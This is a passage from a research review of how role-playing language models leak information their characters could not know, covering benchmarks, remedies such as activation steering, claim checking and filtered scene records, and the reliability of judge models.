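| A label on the speech: not audible | 72.2 |
| The "not audible" label, plus a description of the speech as out of earshot | 46.4 |

With a list of languages, the model has to infer that the character won't understand, which may be why the list worked less well than a direct label. But the label "not audible" requires no inference, and it had the worst result of all. Even with the sentence about the language, six of the 11 models stayed between 39 and 69 points. It is hard to say which kind of secret leaks more, because the order in the table changes with how the secret is marked. Unheard speech leaks 27 points more than foreign speech when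 both have only a label, but unheard speech described as out of earshot leaks 20 points less than foreign speech with the list of languages.

### Stating the limit and ignoring it

Most of the models could state what the character perceived. Zhang showed each model the same record in a separate conversation, outside the role, and asked whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes they had judged correctly, net use was 68.4 points, no better than the overall figure. Misjudging what the character perceived explains more of the leaks of speech the character could not hear, because Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano answered correctly in only 34% and 54% of those scenes.

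Sometimes a character claims not to know something and then reveals it in the same reply. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then added that it was something about the parking lot. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake about Python while playing Beethoven.

Models also make this mistake about people they aren't playing. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave models 1,147 two-sentence stories, such as one where Mary carries a can of mouldy crisps to a supermarket till. Leading models, including GPT-5, were more than 95% accurate at recognising whether the person was aware of the problem, but their accuracy was at least 30% lower at predicting what the person would do next, such as pay for the crisps or report the mould.

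*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that, on the same stories, Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged the person's awareness 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model was systematically choosing what someone who knew about the mould would do. Reminding it of the person's mental state, which it had already shown it could work out, raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%.

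### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

In a second experiment, Zhang reduced the scene record to a single event. The secrets now also included actions the character couldn't see properly and messages addressed to someone else. For example, a character might see Alex put something away but not see what it was or where it went. The characters in the final set of scenes were invented, so the models couldn't have learned anything about them in training. Net use was 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages, 60.6 for hidden actions and 35.6 for foreign speech.

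A model that kept one kind of secret often gave away another, so a test of one kind is a poor guide to the others. Mistral-Small-24B almost never used information from foreign speech, but it repeated unheard speech and private messages in most replies. Gemma-4-12B scored 79 points on private messages and 24 on hidden actions.

The leaks also persisted when Zhang tested four of the models with up to four neutral exchanges between the event and the question, leaving the event in the prompt. Net use was still between 51 and 71 points, and for foreign speech it rose from 42.6 to 58.2.

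Characters also acted on the secrets. When the same four models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact to point to the first place instead of the second made them 49 to 63 points more likely to search the first place. A test that looked only at dialogue would miss this kind of leak. In a stealth game, for example, a guard could walk straight to the player's hiding place without mentioning it.

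### Proprietary models

Zhang also tested six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, on the first experiment's scenes. The companion always asked what had been said, the question that had drawn the most foreign speech from the smaller models. The last row gives the average for those 11 smaller models on the same question.

| Model | Foreign speech | Unheard speech | Permitted use |
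|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 94% |
| 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 | 88% |

Five of the six proprietary models revealed almost none of the secrets while still sharing almost everything they were allowed to. The task is clearly possible, and the low scores don't come from characters refusing to talk.

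Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception. It correctly stated what the character perceived in 96.5% of scenes, so misreading the scenes can't explain its net use of 26 points. These results come from the lowest reasoning setting that each model's provider allows. On a high setting, Sonnet's net use for foreign speech fell to 3 points, and it still relayed everything the character could understand.

More reasoning did not reliably help the open-weight models. Across seven of them, it left net use for foreign speech unchanged and lowered net use for unheard speech by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that improvement came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose net use fell from 73 to 18 points. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, with net use rising from 63 to 89 points. In one case, its reasoning described two people gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its character then told the companion where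 the wallet was.

Size doesn't explain the difference between the two groups either, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only a little better than models a fraction of its size. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 13.9 points in the smallest model to 82.7 in one about eleven times as large, perhaps because the smallest understood less of what it read. Training is a more likely explanation, but the study can't show which part of it matters.

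### The same secret in a different format

Gemma-4-31B had a net use of 51 points for unheard speech in the first experiment but only 4 in an early round of the second. To find out why, Zhang started with the second experiment's prompts and replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from the first: the system prompt, the character sheet, the layout of the scene record or the companion's question. Changing only the layout raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. Changing only the character sheet raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 9 to 68.

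When Zhang repeated the swaps on 96 new scenes, the contrast was even sharper:

| Prompt | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment's format | 0 | 6 |
| With the first experiment's layout | 96 | 12 |
| With the first experiment's character sheet | 0 | 72 |
| With all four parts from the first experiment | 100 | 71 |

A researcher who tested only with the changed layout would conclude that Qwen keeps secrets and Gemma doesn't, and one who tested only with the changed character sheet would conclude the opposite. In every format, at least 92% of each model's replies still used speech that the character could hear, so the changes specifically affected how the models handled secrets.

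Other models were sensitive to different changes. Changing the question alone raised net use to 100 points for both Falcon-H1-34B (from 31) and Seed-OSS-36B (from 60). Changing all four parts raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points, although changing only the layout or only the character sheet had no effect on it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.5 to 13 with all four changed. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point, which is better evidence that they keep to a character's limits than a low score in one format would be.

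Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied prompt details such as punctuation, spacing and capital letters, and found that the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on a single task could change by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the researchers recommended reporting a range of scores across several formats.

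Newer models are steadier, but superficial changes to a question can still lower their scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or stray spaces. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Typos and similar changes to words lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by up to 9.3 and 6.5 points on average, respectively.

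Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of this sensitivity to the scoring. When they gave Gemma 2 a set of science questions with the task worded 12 ways, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a rigid automatic scoring method. When a judge model instead decided whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Romanou and colleagues also found that rewording a question did little harm to most models, while typos and stray characters did more.

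Rigid scoring can't explain Gemma's jump from 0 to 62 points. Zhang's scoring program looks for particular words, but using human labels instead changed net use by at most 2.8 points in any condition checked. A stronger objection is that a new character sheet or question changes the prompt's content as well as its format. But the layout of the scene record, which had by far the largest effect on Gemma, comes closest to a pure change of format.

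A model can therefore pass a benchmark that uses a single prompt format and still leak secrets in a game whose software lays out the scene differently. GPT-4o's conflicting results across benchmarks on questions from other fictional worlds are also less surprising if one change of layout can make a model that keeps secrets reveal nearly all of them.

### Writing like an author

The models may leak secrets because they continue the scene as an author would, using everyone's secrets instead of only what the character knows. Zhang tested this by giving the 11 open-weight models the same scenes with instructions to speak as the character, to write the character's line as the scene's author, or to describe the scene as its narrator.

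| Instruction | Foreign speech | Unheard speech |
|---|---|---|
| Speak as the character | 82 | 87 |
| Write the line as the author | 76 | 81 |
| Describe the scene as the narrator | 95 | 97 |

A narrator is free to reveal what was said, so the last row only confirms that the models had the information. In the other two rows, the models leaked slightly more when playing the character than when writing as the author. They should have leaked much less in the role if playing a character made them adopt that character's point of view. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but it stayed above 60.

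Zhang suggests the habit comes from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters don't notice. Training on many such stories gives a model a lot of practice at continuing scenes from an all-knowing point of view.

An older experiment shows that dialogue written from this position differs from real conversation, and that models trained on it can pick up its flaws. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, simulated two strangers at a party trying to find out whether they had a friend in common. When one model wrote both sides and could see both lists of friends, the shared friend's name came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average. When each stranger had a separate model that saw only its own list, the name came up 39% of the way through. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the all-knowing scripts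 and gave it only one character's information. It picked up implausible strategies from the scripts and got hardly any better at finding the friend.

The similar rates for characters and authors have another possible explanation. In both cases someone asks a question whose answer is in the prompt, and developers train models to answer from the information they receive. This would also explain why foreign speech leaked much more when the companion asked what the speakers had said than when it asked what to do next. The study examined only what the models wrote, not their activations, so it can't separate the two causes. A useful next step would be to run the same scenes on models trained on plenty of fiction but not trained as assistants.

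### Narrators who give the story away

Zhang's scenes are short and contain one secret each. A narrator running an interactive story has to keep many secrets at once, for much longer. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* tests this with 100 films. Each story comes with a list of facts that are true at the start, the main steps of the plot, and a set of plot rules. One rule for *Halloween* is that Laurie must not become aware of Michael before he escapes. The tested model narrates, and a second model acts as a player who tries to skip ahead or break the story. The story ends as soon as a judge model confirms that the narrator has contradicted an established fact, broken a plot rule or ignored what the player did.

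GPT-5.2, the best of six models, got through 20 turns without such an error in 42 of the 100 stories. Depending on the model, 40% to 68% of stories contained a factual contradiction, and 24% to 54% contained a broken plot rule. Revealing something too early can count as either, and the benchmark has no separate figure for it, so these results don't show how often narrators gave secrets away.

The narrator's prompt can contain the secret. When the *Toy Story* narrator named Buzz Lightyear too early, its prompt included a list of facts that mentioned him. But these films are well known, so what the model learned in training is another likely source. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the narrator used Indiana Jones's line about snakes while Jones was still in the temple, long before the scene where the benchmark allows his fear of them to be revealed. Jones presumably knows what he fears, so this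 leak spoils a surprise for the player without giving the character knowledge he shouldn't have.

The difficult player accounts for some of the failures. When GPT-4o mini narrated for a cooperative player instead, the share of stories with a broken plot rule fell from 26% to 9%, though factual contradictions hardly changed. In a small test, one person narrated *Iron Man* for the difficult player and reached all 13 steps of the plot in 19 turns without a contradiction, while five of the six models failed within four turns.

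A text game described in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) avoids such leaks by never telling its narrator where the hidden target is. That is harder with a film, because a narrator who has to guide the player towards Michael's escape needs to know that Michael exists.

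## Keeping a character within its knowledge without silencing it

A character can avoid all leaks by refusing every question, so tests of a remedy should measure both how many leaks it prevents and how much it harms permitted answers. A remedy can make the character over-refuse, as when Harry Potter claims not to know his own Hogwarts house, or make its correct answers vaguer or duller. To prevent leaks, researchers have tried changing the model's weights, its activations, the reasoning around each reply and the text it receives.

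### Training a character to be baffled

The Beethoven character that didn't understand a question about Python learned this reaction from what Shao and colleagues call protective scenes, in which someone keeps asking the character about things it can't know. Fewer than 100 of these scenes per character were enough, compared with an average of about 1,600 ordinary scenes from the character's life. The trained characters also professed ignorance when asked new provoking questions.

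The researchers report that the protective scenes did not interfere with the characters' other abilities, but they support this mainly with sample conversations. A count of ordinary questions answered correctly with and without the scenes would be better evidence. The method also needs a separate copy of the model for each character, which becomes impractical if the character can be at any point in its story. TimeChara has 219 combinations of character and moment, so Ahn and colleagues decided against training.

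It is also easy to tell that Beethoven would not know about Python. In *ERABAL*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions much closer to the limits of a character's knowledge. Their system takes a true statement about the character, has GPT-4 change a detail, and then has it write a question that assumes the changed detail is true. For Harry Potter, the true statement might be that Professor McGonagall gave him his broomstick, and the question might be what he said to Madam Hooch when she gave it to him. GPT-4 writes a good answer based on the true statement and a bad one based on the altered statement.

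The researchers fine-tuned models on the good answers, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The training set had 16,932 conversations with 190 characters. About 65% of the turns were meant to include a question with a planted error, and the rest were ordinary talk.

On a test with different characters, Mistral 7B's accuracy in rejecting questions beyond the character's knowledge rose from 77% to 89%, and its score for knowledge of the character rose from 5.17 to 6.45. Baichuan2 13B also improved on both measures. Both measures probably improved together because a character has to state the truth to correct a false premise, so a model could not do well in training by refusing everything. However, GPT-4 both wrote the training data and judged the answers, so part of the gain may come from the models learning GPT-4's style.

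On CharacterEval's five-point scales, the training lowered Mistral's score for communication skills from 2.64 to 2.28 and its score for empathy from 2.83 to 2.46. It barely changed the score for avoiding knowledge the character shouldn't have (2.53 before and 2.51 after). A model that gets better at rejecting test questions may therefore not get better at avoiding such knowledge in ordinary dialogue.

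Liu and colleagues found a more direct trade-off with RoleRef, their benchmark of questions for characters from novels. They tested full fine-tuning and LoRA, which uses less compute by training a few million added weights and leaving the original billions unchanged. The table shows average scores out of 2 for four models with seven or eight billion weights. The last row shows a method that changes the model's activations without any training.

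| Method | Ordinary | From another story | Contradicts the description | False fact | Missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Changed activations | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Both kinds of training improved the average score on every type of question that the character should refuse or correct, but lowered it on ordinary questions. Mistral 7B fared worst, with full fine-tuning lowering its score on ordinary questions from 1.88 to 1.58 and on missed events from 1.26 to 1.01. The improvement on questions from another story came almost entirely from Qwen2 7B, because the other three models already scored at least 1.94.

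These averages are hard to convert into numbers of refusals because only two of the nine criteria behind them concern refusing the question or noticing a mistake in it. If a gain of 0.11 came entirely from those two, they would have risen by an average of about half a point, a substantial change on a two-point scale. The loss on ordinary questions could come from over-refusal or from a weaker style.

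### Pushing activations towards refusal

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes, which use a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict whether the character should refuse a question. The probes did better when a question conflicted with the character's description than when the model had to remember the plot to recognize the conflict.

A two-dimensional map of Llama 3.1 8B's last layer shows a similar pattern. Questions that conflict with the description lie in a separate area, which the researchers call the rejection region. Most questions with false facts or missed events overlap with the ordinary ones in the "direct response region".

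Their remedy pushes a question's activations towards the rejection region. For each character, they collect N conflicting questions and N ordinary ones, pair them up and average the differences between their activations:

d = (1/N) × Σ (activations for conflicting question i − activations for ordinary question i), summed over i = 1 to N

The result, d, is the rejection direction. Like the Assistant Axis, it is a difference between two averages. The researchers calculate one for each layer and set to zero any component that varies too much from pair to pair. When a new question comes in with activations h, they measure the cosine between h and d. If it is above a threshold, they add a multiple of d:

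New h = h + λ × d

Suppose there are only two pairs of questions, with differences of (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −3). The average is (2, 1, 1), but the third component varies so much that the method sets it to zero, leaving d = (2, 1, 0). A new question with activations (3, 1, 2) has a cosine of 0.84 with d. If the threshold is 0.5 and λ is 0.5, the new activations are (4, 1.5, 2).

This method lowered the average score on ordinary questions by only 0.01. It raised scores modestly elsewhere, by 0.11 for false facts and 0.13 for missed events. When people rated Llama 3 8B's replies, the score rose from 1.62 to 1.78 on questions that contradict the description but stayed at 1.02 on missed events. Full fine-tuning raised the missed-events score to 1.14.

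The threshold may explain why the method does little harm and also why it helps little. Ordinary questions rarely reach the threshold, because their activations seldom point in the rejection direction. Questions about missed events produce much the same activations, so many of them probably don't reach it either. Strengthening the model's reaction to a conflict can't do much when the activations don't reflect the conflict. The method also requires access to the activations, which users of most commercial models don't have, and the researchers did not test it on models with more than eight billion weights.

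### Placing the event before answering

GPT-4 Turbo could usually tell when an event happened in a story, but in character it often talked about events that were still in the character's future. Ahn and colleagues therefore had the model locate the event in a separate step before replying. Their method, Narrative-Experts, first asks the model for the book and chapter of the event in the question. If the event is still to come for the character, the method adds a note to the prompt saying so and telling the model not to answer. Otherwise, it asks the model whether the character was present and, if not, adds a note saying that the reply must not imply that the character was there.

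The table shows the percentage of questions that each model passed before and after this change:

| Model | Future | Missed scenes | Attended scenes | Other past facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 → 94.5 | 74 → 84 | 90 → 83 | 65.5 → 68.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5 → 92.5 | 75 → 90 | 90 → 90 | 59 → 67.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 → 47.5 | 33 → 70 | 91 → 86 | 41.5 → 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 → 55 | 53 → 81 | 63 → 57 | 38 → 42.5 |

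For GPT-4o, the method more than doubled the score on future events but lowered the score on scenes the character had attended by seven points. The researchers attribute this drop to occasional mistakes in the first two steps. For example, if the model wrongly decides that Ron wasn't in the enchanted car, the note will include an instruction not to say that he was. There were only 100 questions of this type, so the drop may be partly due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo's score on them did not fall.

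Other ways of making GPT-4 Turbo reason had little effect. It passed 47% of the questions about the future when given four worked examples and 48% when asked to revise its own answers. The gain seems to come from turning a conclusion about time into an explicit instruction. In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo had placed 83.5% of future events correctly. If it now passed the questions about all of those events and still passed 46.5% of the rest, it would score about 91%, close to its actual 92.5%. Mistral had placed only 30.5% of the events correctly, so it had less knowledge to act on.

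The notes also made the characters slightly less lively. A judge model's rating of GPT-4o for personality fell from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7. The researchers suggest that a character has less room to show personality when it says it doesn't know something, and that the judge seemed to give higher ratings to characters who revealed everything. The extra steps make each reply slower and more expensive. All four models are from 2024 or earlier.

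### Checking a reply before sending it

RoleFact, the correction step that Sadeq and colleagues developed, works on a reply that the model has already written. It splits the reply into separate claims and keeps every claim that the retrieved scenes support. For each remaining claim, it asks the model m times whether the story supports it. If the model says yes k times, the claim stays when

k ÷ m ≥ t

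The researchers set the threshold t at 0.6, so a claim is rejected if the model confirms it only five times out of ten. The model then rewrites the reply without the rejected claims.

On trick questions that mix up two stories, RoleFact raised GPT-3.5's precision (the share of its claims that the evidence supported) from 0.61 to 0.72, while the number of supported claims per reply barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.7. Deleting everything that the retrieved scenes didn't support gave lower precision (0.65) and fewer supported claims (2.8) than RoleFact. Human raters scored RoleFact's replies about the same as the unedited ones for informativeness (5.7 versus 5.8 out of 7) and style (5.3 versus 5.2), and much higher for factuality (6.1 versus 4.9).

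RoleFact also reduced leaks from later in the story. In interviews about a particular scene, claims that revealed the future fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies. When characters continued a scene's dialogue, the number fell from 57.2 to 38.5. In one interview, a user asks Harry, who has just been sorted into his house, what Snape's look means. The unedited reply mentions a prophecy and Snape's "final actions". With RoleFact, Harry thinks the look shows dislike and suspicion.

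However, more than half of the future claims survived in both tasks. One likely reason is that the prompt for the repeated check covers only whether the story supports a claim, not whether the character could know it yet. Snape's true loyalty is a fact of the story, so a model that remembers the ending well could approve a claim that reveals it on every check. Raising t removes more leaks but also makes the replies less informative.

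### Facts tagged with who can know them

All the methods so far leave the model to hold back something it has already retrieved or remembered. Tang and colleagues, the team behind the KBF-QA benchmark (and not the one behind ERABAL), instead limit what a character can retrieve. Their system, ReverieMem, stores 12,468 facts from eight novels, each with a list of the characters who can know it. A character qualifies in any of the four ways that KBF-QA recognises, from taking part in an event to sharing common knowledge. If V(f) is the list for fact f, the facts that character c can search are

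F(c) = all facts f for which c is in V(f)

In *Dracula*, the list of characters who know that Lucy meant to imitate Mina would include Lucy but not Dr Seward, at least until he reads her diary. Until then, a search on Seward's behalf would not find this fact, however closely it matched the question.

ReverieMem also stores a first-person summary of each scene for every main character present, written without access to later scenes. A third store holds examples of how the character speaks and behaves in different situations. To answer a question, the system finds the relevant summaries, identifies what they leave unanswered, and searches the character's permitted facts for the missing details, repeating the search several times if needed. If nothing it finds supports an answer, the system prompts the model to say, in the character's voice, that it doesn't have the information.

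On KBF-QA, ReverieMem answered 68.1% of the questions the character could answer correctly and declined 81.2% of those it couldn't. The researchers also tested versions with one part removed or altered:

| Version | Recall | Refusal | KBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| No scene summaries | 79.6% | 47.0% | 60.9% |
| No store of facts | 10.8% | 93.1% | 17.8% |
| Facts searchable by every character | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
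| Facts with random lists of characters | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

The version without the store of facts declines almost every question, while the version without scene summaries recalls more than the full system but declines fewer than half of the questions it should. Giving every character access to all the facts worsens both recall and refusal, perhaps because facts about other people's lives crowd out the relevant ones.

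ReverieMem has an advantage over the systems it was compared with, because the researchers used its rules about who can know what to decide which KBF-QA questions a character should decline. The researchers themselves also checked both the system's lists and the benchmark's questions. Its lead of 34.6 points over the next best system therefore shows how much accurate lists help, but not how well it would do if other people had decided who knows what. The random lists, a deliberately extreme case of inaccurate records, cut recall by more than half.

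### Taking the secret out of the scene

A game's software already records who witnessed what, so there is no need to reconstruct it. Zhang tested several ways of using such a record to stop a character from repeating things it couldn't hear, see or understand.

The list-first prompt tells the model to "list only what X can perceive and understand right now" and then answer from the list. In the experiment on foreign and unheard speech, it cut net use (leaks adjusted for guessing) by an average of 64.7%. When a translator had made the speech understandable, characters passed it on only two percentage points less often.

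The results depended on whether the model could write a list that left out what the character couldn't know. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B, did so and then leaked almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, so it was usually answering from a list that contained the secret. Six of the 11 models often listed speech as heard when the character had not heard it.

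With the self-filter, the model also decides what the character can perceive. The character view instead uses a program that reads the access records, keeps every event the character can perceive and replaces the others with whatever the character can still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away," so the model never receives the hidden content. The table compares these two methods with the full record on six models. Each cell gives net use in percentage points, then permitted use.

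| Type of secret | Full record | Self-filter | Character view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unheard speech | 57.2; 89.7% | 47.7; 93.5% | 0.1; 89.0% |
| Foreign speech | 31.0; 91.5% | 2.0; 62.9% | −0.1; 87.8% |
| Hidden actions | 45.7; 79.3% | 22.2; 81.5% | −0.1; 80.5% |
| Private messages | 56.8; 94.2% | 4.8; 53.0% | 0.0; 90.9% |

The self-filter let through most of the speech the character hadn't heard. It stopped nearly all leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also removed much that the character was entitled to know. Qwen3.8-27B reduced one conversation to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when its character understood Japanese, and its use of such speech when permitted fell from 86% to zero.

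The character view stopped almost every leak. In this comparison, it lowered permitted use by 3.7 points for foreign speech and 3.3 for private messages. It cut average net use from 60.7 points to zero in the larger final test, which used all 11 open-weight models and new scenes, while permitted use rose by 0.6 points. It also stopped hidden facts from influencing where characters chose to search.

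Replacing a hidden event with the part a character could observe works better than deleting it. Both methods stop the leak, but a character who saw Alex put something away should be able to say so. Across four models, characters mentioned the observable part in every reply when the program replaced the event, but in only 32% of replies when the program deleted it.

### Wrong records and remembered plots

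ReverieMem and the character view both need correct records of who knows what. If a game's software marks a whisper as audible to everyone, the character view will include it. If it marks a public announcement as unheard, the character won't be able to repeat it, however capable the model is. Busy scenes with many characters will be harder to record correctly than Zhang's short ones. When such records aren't available, Zhang recommends the list-first prompt, with a check that the list contains nothing hidden from the character.

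For a novel, someone has to create the records. Tang and colleagues had a language model draft them, then checked each fact against its scene and corrected or removed the doubtful ones. That is feasible for eight books but would be a lot of work for a service with thousands of characters.

Even perfect records control only what enters the prompt, and the model still has what it learned in training. This was not a problem in the final test of the character view, because no model could have learned in training that an invented volunteer had left a glove in a church. It is a problem for a first-year Harry, because the model may already know what happens to him in later years. ReverieMem failed to decline 18.8% of the questions it should have, although its search is supposed to exclude the facts that answer them. Some of those answers may be guesses, but others may come from training, since a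 model is likely to remember *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*.

The best results on TimeChara came from combining a restricted search with an explicit warning. When Ahn and colleagues limited GPT-4o's search to earlier passages, it passed 51% of the questions about the future, little more than without any search. When they added Narrative-Experts, it passed 95.5%. The combination also passed 86% of the questions about scenes the character had attended and 79.5% of those about other past facts, compared with 68.5% on the latter for Narrative-Experts without the search. A game set in a famous story would probably need both a filter for the secrets in its own records and a check on the plot that the model remembers.

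## Whether the scores can be trusted, and what they reward

Most scores for role-play, including much of the evidence for these remedies, come from judge models. GPT-4 Turbo scored the replies in TimeChara, including its own, and GPT-4o did the same in RoleRef. Judge models are much faster and cheaper than human judges, but a model that often portrays characters wrongly may also fail to recognise a correct portrayal.

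### Working out who is speaking

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives judge models a simpler task than rating a performance. The judge reads two lines of dialogue, is told who spoke the first, and has to work out who spoke the second. It sees descriptions of the candidates, usually four, and assigns each a probability. The researchers argue that a judge that can't match a line to its speaker can't be trusted to rate how well a line suits a character.

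The test contains 28,565 exchanges, all from human sources: 26,208 from 771 English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays, and 699 from videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels of knowledge. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates are characters with descriptions very similar to the right one's. The researchers started with more than 110,000 exchanges. They removed very short replies and any exchange where another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability above 50%, which left about a quarter. The table shows a selection of the results.

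| Judge | Right answer ranked first | Right answer in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 92.6% |
| People, on 50 questions | 90.8% | – |

In one exchange, Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and then talks about his suspicions. Ron replies that Harry is "getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy". A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% probability of being the speaker and Ron 10%, partly because the tone seemed too measured for Ron. A judge normally knows which character it is rating, so it wouldn't make this exact mistake. But a judge with such a fixed idea of Ron could give a model a lower score for playing him as the author wrote him.

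The human score isn't directly comparable with the others. Twenty students answered 50 questions that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence, so R1 would have scored zero on them. Zhou and colleagues expect that people would do even better on the full test, which is plausible for novels. But only three of the 50 questions came from screenplays, and people averaged 60% on those, compared with 93% on the questions from novels. Gemini also scored 60% on the screenplay questions.

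The scores probably understate how well the models identify speakers in ordinary dialogue, because the researchers kept only exchanges that Qwen-max found hard. Some questions also seem to contain errors. One, from *A Storm of Swords*, gives Tywin Lannister as the correct speaker, although the accompanying analysis explains why it must be his son Tyrion. Another lists Huck Finn and Huckleberry Finn as separate candidates.

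The newest models in the test date from mid-2025, so current judges may well do better. Models trained to reason before answering had some of the best scores. Fine-tuning for role-play made two ByteDance models worse at the task, so training a model to play characters doesn't necessarily help it recognise them.

### One overall rating or three narrower ones

Many judges give each reply a single rating for how well it fits the character. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that such ratings changed noticeably when the researchers used a different judge, replaced a five-point scale with a seven-point one, or adjusted the randomness setting for the judge's output.

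To test the judges, the researchers took replies written to express one of the Big Five personality traits and created mismatches between persona and reply. In the easier set, they kept the reply and reversed the persona, for example by changing "very open to new ideas" to "not open at all". In the harder set, they swapped either the persona or the reply for one based on a different trait.

Their alternative, PRISM, splits the rating into three questions: what the reply is trying to do, how it treats the other person, and how it is worded. For each question, the judge chooses between A (fits the persona), B (unclear) and C (doesn't fit). PRISM then averages the probabilities that the judge gives to A:

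PRISM score = (P(A) for aim + P(A) for attitude + P(A) for wording) ÷ 3

Suppose a lighthouse keeper who dislikes visitors tells one, "Come up, come up! Mind the third step, she's loose." If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, his score is their average, 0.4. The separate probabilities show that he sounds like a lighthouse keeper but is far too welcoming.

The next table gives the results on the harder set. The pairwise score compares each match with its mismatches one at a time, counting a win as 1 and a tie as a half. The last column is stricter, because the match must score higher than every mismatch and a tie counts as a failure.

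| Judge | Method | Pairwise score | Match ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | One rating | 71.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | PRISM | 80.9% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | One rating | 58.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | PRISM | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral | One rating | 57.5% | 20.0% |
| Mistral | PRISM | 71.7% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | One rating | 78.9% | 44.6% |

Llama's 3.9% is far below the 33% it would get by ranking the three options at random, so most of its failures must be ties. A judge that can only give whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often rate two replies the same, while PRISM's probabilities almost never tie.

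On the easier set, where each match has only one mismatch, ties can be separated from errors using the published scores. With one rating, Llama ranked the match higher 55.2% of the time, tied 31.3% of the time and got the order wrong 13.5% of the time. With PRISM, it got the order wrong 6.7% of the time and never tied. PRISM halved the errors, but most of the improvement in the stricter measure came from breaking ties. With one rating, GPT-5.4 never got the order wrong on this set and tied only 3% of the time.

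The gain may also come more from using probabilities than from asking three questions. When Llama answered only the question about wording, it ranked the match first 61% of the time on the harder set, about the same as with all three. Scoring one overall A, B or C question by its probabilities would show how much splitting it into three adds. PRISM needs access to those probabilities, so it mainly suits open-weight models.

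Some of the replies labeled as mismatches are debatable. In a sample of 50 groups from the harder set, human ratings put the matching reply first only 75% of the time. One supposed mismatch for a very agreeable person is an extravert's reply that warmly thanks a friend and offers to take them out for dinner, but an agreeable person might easily say that too.

### Giving the judge the answer

A judge that relies on its memory of a novel may miss that a character has revealed something too early. Ahn and colleagues therefore gave their judge a label stating what the character should know. When Hermione answers a question about the enchanted car, for example, the label includes the scene and an instruction that she must not claim to have been there. They marked 300 replies by hand and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both judged replies more accurately with the labels. In a separate check, human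 raters marked the replies to 50 questions under four methods, and their results closely followed the judge's.

Labels work well for knowledge because there is usually a clear right answer, but they can't do much to resolve disagreements about personality. When pairs of people checked TimeChara's own sample answers, they agreed 90% of the time on whether an answer respected the limits of the character's knowledge. They gave the same personality rating, on a scale of 1 to 7, only 32% of the time.

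Someone also has to write the key, which is practical for prepared questions but not for open-ended conversation. If the key contains a mistake, or only one of several reasonable readings of a character, the judge will score every model against it.

### Training a judge on human ratings

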